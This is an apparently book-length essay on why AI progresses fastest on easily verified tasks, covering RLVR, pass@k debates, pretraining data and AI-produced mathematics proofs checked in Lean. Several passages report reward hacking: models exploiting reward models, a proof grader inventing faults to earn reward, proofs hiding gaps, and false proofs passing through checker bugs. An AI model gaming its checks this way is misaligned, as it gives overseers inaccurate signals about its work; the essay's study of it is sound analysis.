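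People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a contest problem or good tests for a program. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, its result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed.

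Wei's main evidence, that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, is weak. As he says, it is hard for a benchmark to become popular if it is hard to verify. Nearly all the well-known benchmarks are therefore checkable, including the ones AI has not solved, and there are few uncheckable ones to compare them with. He argues more persuasively that a fast and accurate check lets a developer make many informative updates to a model.

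Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reached a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, he argues, the best guide to whether a computer could take over a job was whether someone could specify the job as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now, he says, the best guide is whether a model can practise the job, which means it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Abilities that a model can't practise in this way have to come from imitation or, "fingers crossed", from generalisation. He thinks this difference makes progress so uneven.

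### What a task needs

A task with a definite answer is still unsuitable if a program can't check that answer. Toner gives the example of a proposed route for synthesising a chemical, which either works or doesn't but has to be tested in a laboratory. A program can instantly check many of the rules set for a poem, even though there is no single right poem. She notes that the Allen Institute for AI has trained a model on tasks of this sort, such as writing an answer of a given length or including certain keywords.

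The check has to be quick because the method needs so many attempts. Marking R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken about 440,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 200 people. The developer also needs a large stock of problems, or the model may memorise the answers. The problems must vary in difficulty so that, as the model improves, there are always some it solves only part of the time.

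The check must also be hard to pass without solving the problem, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 16 attempts, and GRPO will then reinforce the reasoning that preceded the lucky guess. Contest problems with numerical answers largely avoid this. Programming tests are less reliable, because they cover only the cases their writer thought of. Keles, whose essay on verification Wei recommends, later argued that verification is not sufficient as a general principle, partly because two people would not write the same tests for the same system.

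In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, the edited transcript of a talk, Karpathy (2026) describes the effect of such gaps in his own programming. He complains that code written by AI works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program, they could not do it. He suspects that training has included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. This is one programmer's impression, but it is useful because a lack of interest or data does not easily explain why models improved faster at passing tests than at writing simple code. Developers care a great deal about code, and models have read a lot of it.

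### Choosing among many attempts

A verifier is also useful after training. If a model makes *k* attempts at a problem and a program can recognise a right answer, one success is enough. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. But a model that averages 5% over a whole benchmark may always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the rest, in which case 100 attempts are no better than one.

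Without a verifier, one can take the most common answer from many attempts. This raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. *DeepSeekMath* reports that voting over 64 attempts raised an earlier DeepSeek model's MATH score from 51.7% to 60.9%. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, whereas a verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once. Voting would therefore fail on the problem that the model solves 5% of the time if the model gave the same wrong answer more often than that.

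When a model rarely succeeds, the verifier must be extremely accurate. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, about 99% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Fields with nearly infallible checks therefore have a large advantage. Examples include mathematics written for a proof checker and security exercises in which the model must retrieve a hidden string.

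A problem that nobody has solved has no answer key, but a program can still check a proof or measure how good a proposed solution is. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Wei observes that when the problem a system practised on is the one people want solved, it doesn't matter if the system does well only on that problem, though machine learning researchers usually worry about this.

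### Checkable tasks that lagged

Reading an analogue clock has every property on Wei's list. A program can draw millions of clock faces, each with a known time, and can give partial credit based on how many minutes off the answer is. Yet leading models read clocks poorly in 2025, when they were strong at contest mathematics. Computer use and the games of ARC-AGI-3 also had automatic checks, but models lagged at both.

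These cases show that being able to check answers to a task is not enough to make a model good at it. They don't refute Wei's law, which is about how easily developers could train a model on a task, not whether they have done so. But using the law to predict what a model will be able to do also requires knowing what its developer chose to train it on.

Karpathy later explained uneven progress by whether a skill is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. He attributes much of the sharp improvement at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add to pretraining, though he notes that some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he says that progress in programming and in finding security flaws has been dramatic because the rewards are verifiable and because businesses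 will pay for the results, so the largest part of each team works on these skills.

Developers' interest is a plausible missing ingredient, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can explain success or failure on any checkable task by saying that the laboratories did or did not care about it. Avoiding this circularity would require a separate measure of interest, such as the computing power or the number of training problems a developer devoted to each task. Another test would be to train a model on a neglected but checkable task and see whether performance improves as quickly as it did in mathematics. Karpathy expects that it would, and he advises founders of new companies to look for such tasks.

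A skill might lag even when a developer cares a great deal about it. A model that almost never wins an unfamiliar game gets almost no training signal from GRPO, even with a perfect check. Attempts at long desktop tasks are also slower and more expensive to run than attempts at contest problems.

### Rewards for open-ended work

Before RLVR, developers were already using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could not check. In place of the check they used a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people, or another model, would prefer. Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" in 2024, in remarks quoted by Willison (2024). He warned that a model in training soon finds answers that score well with the reward model without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and code for this reason.

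DeepSeek did use them in the last stage of R1's training, to reward helpfulness and harmlessness. Between the last two columns of the table above, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME barely changed. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains by some measures without an objective check, but these measures were not independent of the training. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its own models compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Some of the improvement may come from producing answers that language models rate highly, rather than answers that people find more useful.

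DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when they were used for longer. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps on rewards from fixed rules. The two runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that a less reliable check limits how long training can usefully continue.

A newer approach is to break a vague goal into a rubric, a list of specific requirements, and have a model grade each one. Jin and colleagues used rubrics to train a model to build small web applications. One requirement might be that a panel opens when the user clicks a button. An application with a formatting or source-code error scores 0, and one that would fail when run scores 0.1. Any other application scores 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the total penalty for the requirements it misses. If the penalties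 total 0.25, the score is 0.8. Flawed applications in a group can therefore get different scores, and GRPO can learn from the differences.

The grader also identifies the lines of code that probably caused each failure. If an application scores below its group's average, those lines count three times as much in the update. This partly corrects a weakness of GRPO, which treats every token alike. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this training raised the model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of web applications, by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%. It raised the score on ArtifactsBench, another such benchmark, by 4.48 points to 76.19.

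These gains weaken the claim that a task must have a definite answer or a conventional test suite. They do less to challenge the broader claim that checkability matters, because the rubric makes the task more checkable. Web applications are also a favourable case, since a grader can often tell from the code whether a button will work. A rubric for a legal strategy or a novel would leave much more to the grader's judgement, and Toner points out that nothing guarantees that a model's judgement will reflect what people care about. The approach may still work in some fields, because people often recognise good work that they could not have done themselves.

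Karpathy thinks almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and he suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing. If he is right, progress should be slower on tasks with worse checks, but not absent. A grader that worked well in every field would remove most of that difference. In 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had built such a "universal verifier", but nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

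## What pretraining supplies, and whether reinforcement learning adds new skills

RLVR teaches a model nothing about a problem that the model never solves, so the first successes have to come from earlier training. A second cause of the rapid gains in mathematics and coding may therefore be that pretraining prepares models better for these subjects than for others.

People publish a lot of mathematics and code, and they usually show the steps. A textbook solution sets out each line of algebra in order, and a public software project contains the program, its tests and a history of repairs. But a nurse who notices that a patient is getting worse may record only the conclusion. Predicting the next token therefore gives a model practice at the intermediate steps of algebra but very little at those of nursing.

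Developers also add such text deliberately. DeepSeek built the model in *DeepSeekMath* by taking a model it had already trained on code and continuing to pretrain it on a mixture that included 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that most progress in AI comes from adding more and better data. It describes an industry that employs hundreds of experts to write example solutions and marking guides for each skill, even one as narrow as polishing Word documents. These examples give a model some chance of succeeding at a task, and reinforcement learning then uses computing power to find more successes to learn from. The essay's evidence is mostly job advertisements and the industry's revenue, which show that developers value the data but don't show how much it improves a model.

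Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the effect. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a public recipe for building a model, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for research mathematics. It also doesn't separate the effect of mathematics and code from that of other improvements in the data.

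### Experiments with code and worked solutions

For their 2024 paper *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion weights with and without code in the training data. Adding code improved scores on ordinary-language reasoning questions, which involved no programming, by up to 8.2% in relative terms. This is a modest gain that would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

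DeepSeek ran a similar test for mathematics. It trained one copy of a small model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on the same amount of general text, then trained both on the same mathematical text. The copy trained on code did slightly better at mathematics.

In the 2024 paper *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the pretraining documents that influenced particular answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a document had counted for more or less in training. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but rarely the answers to simple mathematics questions. For mathematics, they tended to show how to solve that type of problem, often with a formula or code, and the same documents influenced answers to questions of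 that type with different numbers.

This suggests that the models learned procedures from worked examples rather than merely storing answers. But influence scores are estimates, and the researchers did not retrain the models without those documents. The questions were also no harder than solving a linear equation.

### What OpenAI's base models suggest

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes models' abilities mostly to pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities that a base model already has. He measures a base model by its log-perplexity, or loss, on text held out from training. This was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model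 at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the 0.76 model.

Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that strong mathematics and cybersecurity would appear at these levels. The figures therefore don't explain why those abilities appeared and others did not. The measure may track them partly because the held-out text is OpenAI's own internal code. We might expect a model that predicts code better to improve more at programming than at legal advice, for example.

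In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on Pachocki's post, points out that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, so post-training seems to have greatly improved mathematical ability even though the base model had hardly changed. Scores later rose to 98%, after base models had started improving again, though OpenAI may also have improved its post-training.

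The flat period may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to the commentary, there is a concern that the figures may not correct for this change. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that how OpenAI measured log-perplexity affected the shape of the graph.

### Chess and undisclosed data

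An outsider can mistake the effect of a data choice for the effect of a larger model. Karpathy's example, mentioned earlier, is the improvement at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he links to chess data that someone at OpenAI added to pretraining. He makes the claim cautiously, and the source is a summary of his talk that he had a language model write.

His account has some independent support. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. The paper does not report how many games there were or how much they helped. But a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released six months after GPT-4 played better chess than GPT-4 did as a chatbot, so the improvement was not a simple jump between two generations.

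A small model can play reasonable chess. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) describes a model with only 50 million weights, fewer than the smallest of the Pythia models discussed earlier. After training from scratch on records of chess games, it played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 was larger than its predecessor could easily have credited its chess ability to its size. People could make the same mistake about mathematics, because leading developers do not publish how much mathematical text they add to their training data.

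### Why the better model can lose after many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only draws out what pretraining supplied. Much of the argument is about pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even in many attempts.

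The comparison can reverse as *k* grows. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a test. After training, it has a 90% chance on seven problems in ten and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts and can solve more of the problems.

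*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. Its mathematics tests mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights with copies trained by RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests in coding and visual reasoning gave the same result, although most of the models in those tests had some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

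Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. They checked 25 from a set of school word problems, and the base model had at least one sound solution to 24. On the 2024 AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. The second sample is very small, but results on coding problems support the finding, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

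Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RLVR had made existing methods more reliable without adding new ones, and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation from a stronger model did extend this range, which shows that the test can detect an expansion and makes the negative result for RLVR more convincing.

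The training problems may have limited what RLVR could add. Many of the mathematics models were trained on school word problems and MATH, and the base models could already solve many problems of that kind. RLVR could therefore strengthen methods the models already had, with little need for new ones.

### Longer training and harder problems

In the 2025 paper *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disputed the conclusion. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. Gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests, performance over many attempts fell after training, as Yue and colleagues would expect, so the two papers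 agree more about mathematics than their conclusions suggest.

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (a different Yue) varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they could control exactly what the models had seen. They report that reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when its problems were somewhat harder than those in pretraining but still within the models' reach. It also helped models apply a method in an unfamiliar setting only if pretraining had included a few examples from that setting.

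This would explain why training on school mathematics added so little to models that could already do it. If so, one remedy is to make the problems harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this kind of graded sequence, called a curriculum, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model.

### Improvement under random rewards

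The strangest evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing skills is that some models improve when the rewards have nothing to do with the answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 school competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards carried no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems.

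The researchers' explanation relies on clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% stops gaining at 1.2%. A token at 90% would have a limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping does not stop its increase. Over many random updates, the model therefore drifts towards whatever it already tends to do. This model tended to work through problems by writing code, even without running it, which led to right answers more often than its other approaches. Models from the Llama and OLMo families generally did not benefit from random rewards.

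The model may also have seen the test questions before. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word more than half of the time (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). On newly generated calculations, correct rewards gave it a stable improvement but random ones did not, so the benchmark gains from random rewards should not be generalised to RLVR as a whole. They do show that a higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning need not mean that the model learned anything from the rewards. This is a particular problem for this dispute because Yue and colleagues, like many others, used Qwen2.5 models.

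### Experiments on combining skills

A clearer test of whether training creates an ability is to teach a model two skills separately and see whether it learns to combine them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, did this with biographies of invented people, so that the model could not have read the answers in pretraining. One skill was recalling facts from the biographies it had trained on, and the other was using new facts given in the prompt. A combined question might ask for the occupation of a magazine chief editor's business partner. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

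Each question chained together two to five relations, such as "business partner" followed by "occupation". The researchers tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on chains it had practised, on new chains of familiar relations, and on chains with at least one relation that had never appeared in a practice question. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Practised chains | New chains | Chains with an unpractised relation |
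|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the two skills separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Fine-tuning on combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning on separate and combined questions together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

A model fine-tuned on combined questions did very well on familiar chains but badly on unpractised relations, where it scored 18.4% (the paper elsewhere gives 7.8% for what appears to be the same test). Teaching the two skills first and then using reinforcement learning to combine them raised the score to 50.9%. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well after the same reinforcement learning.

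Cheng and colleagues also compared the models over up to 512 attempts, and the model that had learned the separate skills did not catch up with its reinforcement-trained copy. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning created a new ability. When the starting model had instead trained on combined questions, the gap had almost closed by 32 attempts. They interpret this as reinforcement learning drawing out an ability the model already had.

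The last row of the table weakens the claim that reinforcement learning is essential. Fine-tuning on a mixture of separate and combined questions, without reinforcement learning, reached 43.3% on unpractised relations, so the choice of examples may account for much of the improvement. Failing 512 times also does not prove that a model lacked an ability, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has only a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 512.

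He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked whether training a model on separate skills is enough for it to combine them. Their tasks used data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. A single-skill task might be to insert one number into a list, and a combined task might be to make a series of insertions and deletions and give the final list. They trained one copy of a model with 4 billion weights on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps.

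The copy trained on single operations often improved at those but gained little on combined tasks. The copy trained on combined tasks improved at them and stayed about as good at single operations. The difference was greatest when the model had to work on separate branches of a problem and then merge the results. On these problems, every version was almost perfect at the individual operations, but the score of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task as problems grew longer. The comparison is slightly biased towards combined training, because each combined problem gives practice at several operations. However, a lack of practice cannot explain why a model that is already almost perfect at each step fails at the whole task.

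Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate, as they do over the many checkpoints of a long computer task. He and colleagues prove a more general limit:

chance of failing the combined task ≤ *C* × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations in training. *C* measures how poorly those operations represent the situations that arise during the combined task, and it is normally at least as large as the number of steps. In the worst case, every combined task passes through every situation. A model that makes a mistake in just one of 20 situations would then be 95% accurate on single operations but fail every combined task.

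Combined training did not teach the model operations it had never practised. He and colleagues tested models on harder data structures that required an additional skill, such as dividing points in two dimensions, and on ordinary-language versions of familiar tasks. The gains were small. Training directly on the harder structures produced much larger gains, so the model could learn the missing skills but had not acquired them from related practice.

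### What would reconcile the results

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by He and colleagues both suggest that a model needs the component skills and also practice at using them together. He and colleagues found training on separate skills inadequate. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with separate skills, but their successful method ended with practice on combined questions. When they used reinforcement learning only on the separate skills, the score on unpractised relations rose from 24.1% to just 27.9%, and the score on practised chains fell.

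The larger dispute depends partly on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a base model gets each right 40% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 9,500 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Someone comparing the models over a few hundred attempts would probably say that training had created an ability, while someone looking at the individual steps would say that it had made existing abilities more reliable.

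On this view, reinforcement learning should add most when a model has all the component skills but almost never completes the whole task. It should do little to widen the range of problems a model can solve when the base model already solves those problems regularly, which fits the results of Yue and colleagues. It should fail when a necessary skill is missing, which fits the weak transfer that He and colleagues found. *ProRL* is harder to classify, because the starting model may have failed every attempt either because it lacked a skill or because it very rarely combined the skills it had.

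To test this account, researchers would need to measure each component skill before training, let the model make enough attempts to reveal very rare successes, and then predict which new problems the trained model would solve. The reinforcement learning experiments in this dispute all used models of at most 32 billion weights, and probably little training by the standards of leading laboratories. Much longer reinforcement learning might still produce methods with no recognisable precursor in the base model. OpenAI could test the role of pretraining more directly by giving its 0.91 and 0.76 base models the same reinforcement learning and comparing them on open mathematics problems.

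## Mathematics: from school problems to open research questions

AI systems have a long public record in mathematics, progressing from problems with an answer key to problems that nobody had solved. In 2021, OpenAI tested a model on word problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to answer. It scored 55%, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same test, according to Mint. By 2023, OpenAI's best model passed that test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but it scored only 23% on the hardest problems in a set from high-school competitions. By the end of 2024, after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, its leading model scored 95% on the competition test.

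The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, requires written proofs instead of final numbers. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of its six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think, working entirely in ordinary language, solved five and earned 35 points, enough for gold. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026) explains that the contest's coordinators marked Gemini's work, while three former medallists marked the work of an OpenAI model that also earned 35. Several models reportedly earned all 42 points in 2026, but the coordinators did not certify those scores.

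### Proofs without an answer key

Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, valid or not, ends with the same statement, so a program can't grade the proof by comparing its ending with an answer key. The program has to check the reasoning, and one false step can invalidate a long argument.

Training on final answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to avoid false steps, because it rewards a correct number even if two mistakes cancelled out. In April 2025, users of the proof-checking language Lean discussed a paper that had graded models on full proofs for problems from the US national olympiad. One user argued in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that scores on easier tests such as the AIME were badly inflated, partly because problems had leaked into the training data, though he still thought the models were doing some sort of reasoning.

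Instead of using an answer key, developers can have the model write proofs in a formal language and check them with a program, or have another model grade proofs written in ordinary language.

### Formal proofs in Lean

A formal proof is one that a program can check step by step. In Lean, the program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, from definitions, or from theorems that someone has already proved. Many of those definitions and theorems come from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users build together. Here is a short statement in Lean:

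```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)
```

In words, if the natural numbers *a* and *b* are both even, then *a* + *b* is even. The labels `ha` and `hb` let a proof refer to the two assumptions.

The training loop starts when a person, or a model that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, writes a statement like this one. The model in training then proposes a step, such as writing *a* as *m* + *m* and *b* as *n* + *n*, which the assumptions allow. Lean accepts the step and returns what is left to prove, which is that some number *r* satisfies *a* + *b* = *r* + *r*. If the model proposes *r* = *m*, Lean rejects it because the equation does not follow. If the model proposes *r* = *m* + *n*, Lean accepts it and the proof is complete. RLVR then reinforces the steps of the accepted proof. The improved model moves on to harder statements and can use theorems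 it has already proved as single steps.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof in roughly this way, on millions of statements that a language model had translated into Lean. Translation errors do little harm during training, since the system can still practise on a mistranslated problem, but they matter a great deal when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true.

This method's great strength is that Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a mathematician can trust one that passes even if the model also proposed thousands of flawed ones. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) makes this point about recent results. Lean also gives feedback after each step, so a model can abandon a bad approach early instead of finishing a proof that fails.

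But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, which may not say what the mathematician meant. It would accept a proof that every natural number below zero is both even and odd, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. When a statement depends on hundreds of definitions, one mistake could make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivially true in the same way. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, also notes that bugs in Lean's kernel, the part that does the final checking, have let language models pass false proofs. Running several independently written checkers on the same proof reduces that risk. Someone must also define every object in Lean before a proof can be checked, which takes a lot of work in fields that Mathlib barely covers.

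### Models that grade written proofs

People have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean. In the informal route, the model writes proofs in ordinary language. A grading model checks each proof against a rubric, lists the faults it finds and gives a score, which is the reward in reinforcement learning.

In November 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that uses one model to grade proofs. The grader gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor gaps and 0 to one with a fatal error. DeepSeek trained it on proofs that experts had scored, but found that a grader could earn full reward by giving the right score while reporting faults that did not exist. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real.

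This method needs no translation, works in fields that Mathlib doesn't cover, and can reward a proof that is nearly right. Its weakness is reward hacking. If a proof that covers a gap with "it is easy to see" earns the same score as one that fills the gap, training will encourage the model to hide gaps this way. Grading each proof several times helps if the grader makes different mistakes each time, but not if it always misses the same kind of error. Developers can also combine the two methods, using ordinary language to find an argument and Lean to check the result.

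### The research results and who has checked them

Someone also has to confirm that a research result is new. Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's models initially found solutions to ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by searching the literature. By his count, the models have since produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*.

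Mathematicians checked the early results of 2026 by reading them. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, verified the construction and wrote it up. The same month, Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems about the sizes of sets of sums and checked one answer himself. On a harder problem, the model improved on work by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, who judged the new proof almost certainly correct (The Decoder, *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*).

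Alpöge and Claude then found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample was hard to find but quick to check, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026).

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One gave the first example of a group that is not "sofic", meaning a group that arrangements of finitely many objects cannot approximate. Another showed that when the lines between points are coloured with *k* colours, the number of points needed to force a triangle of a single colour grows faster than exponentially in *k*. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, treated all ten as solved and called them "extraordinarily impressive", but didn't describe how anyone had checked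 the solutions.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof, along with a Lean version, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) points out that the result is for a fluid that an outside force acts on. The official prize problem accepts a breakdown of that kind. The day before OpenAI published, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result with Alpöge and accused OpenAI of misconduct.

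A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). If so, the theorem is probably true, but no program has checked the written proof.

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed it four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. About 42% had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and had revised fourteen more.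 Leech and colleagues consider that number of repairs normal for research mathematics, although most of the manuscripts had been public for less than a week at the time.

One of the better-supported results is a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of ½. These points determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. The claimed proof about which equations have solutions in fractions is less well supported, because it depends on two other results from the same release that were both unconfirmed at the time of the review.

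On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It released the text of the other two but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. Five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted that proof on 10 November. They had checked that its Lean version, about a million lines of code, addressed the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the written text. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof does not address the other half of the official prize problem, the "mass gap".

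The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November, written in 17 million lines of Lean, has the strongest formal check of all. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on four grounds. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the finished ones had found a fault, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

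Nobody yet fully understands this proof. Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had still not decided in December whether to award it, and its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a proof that a fluid can break down without any outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it (Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*).

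### How much effort a result takes

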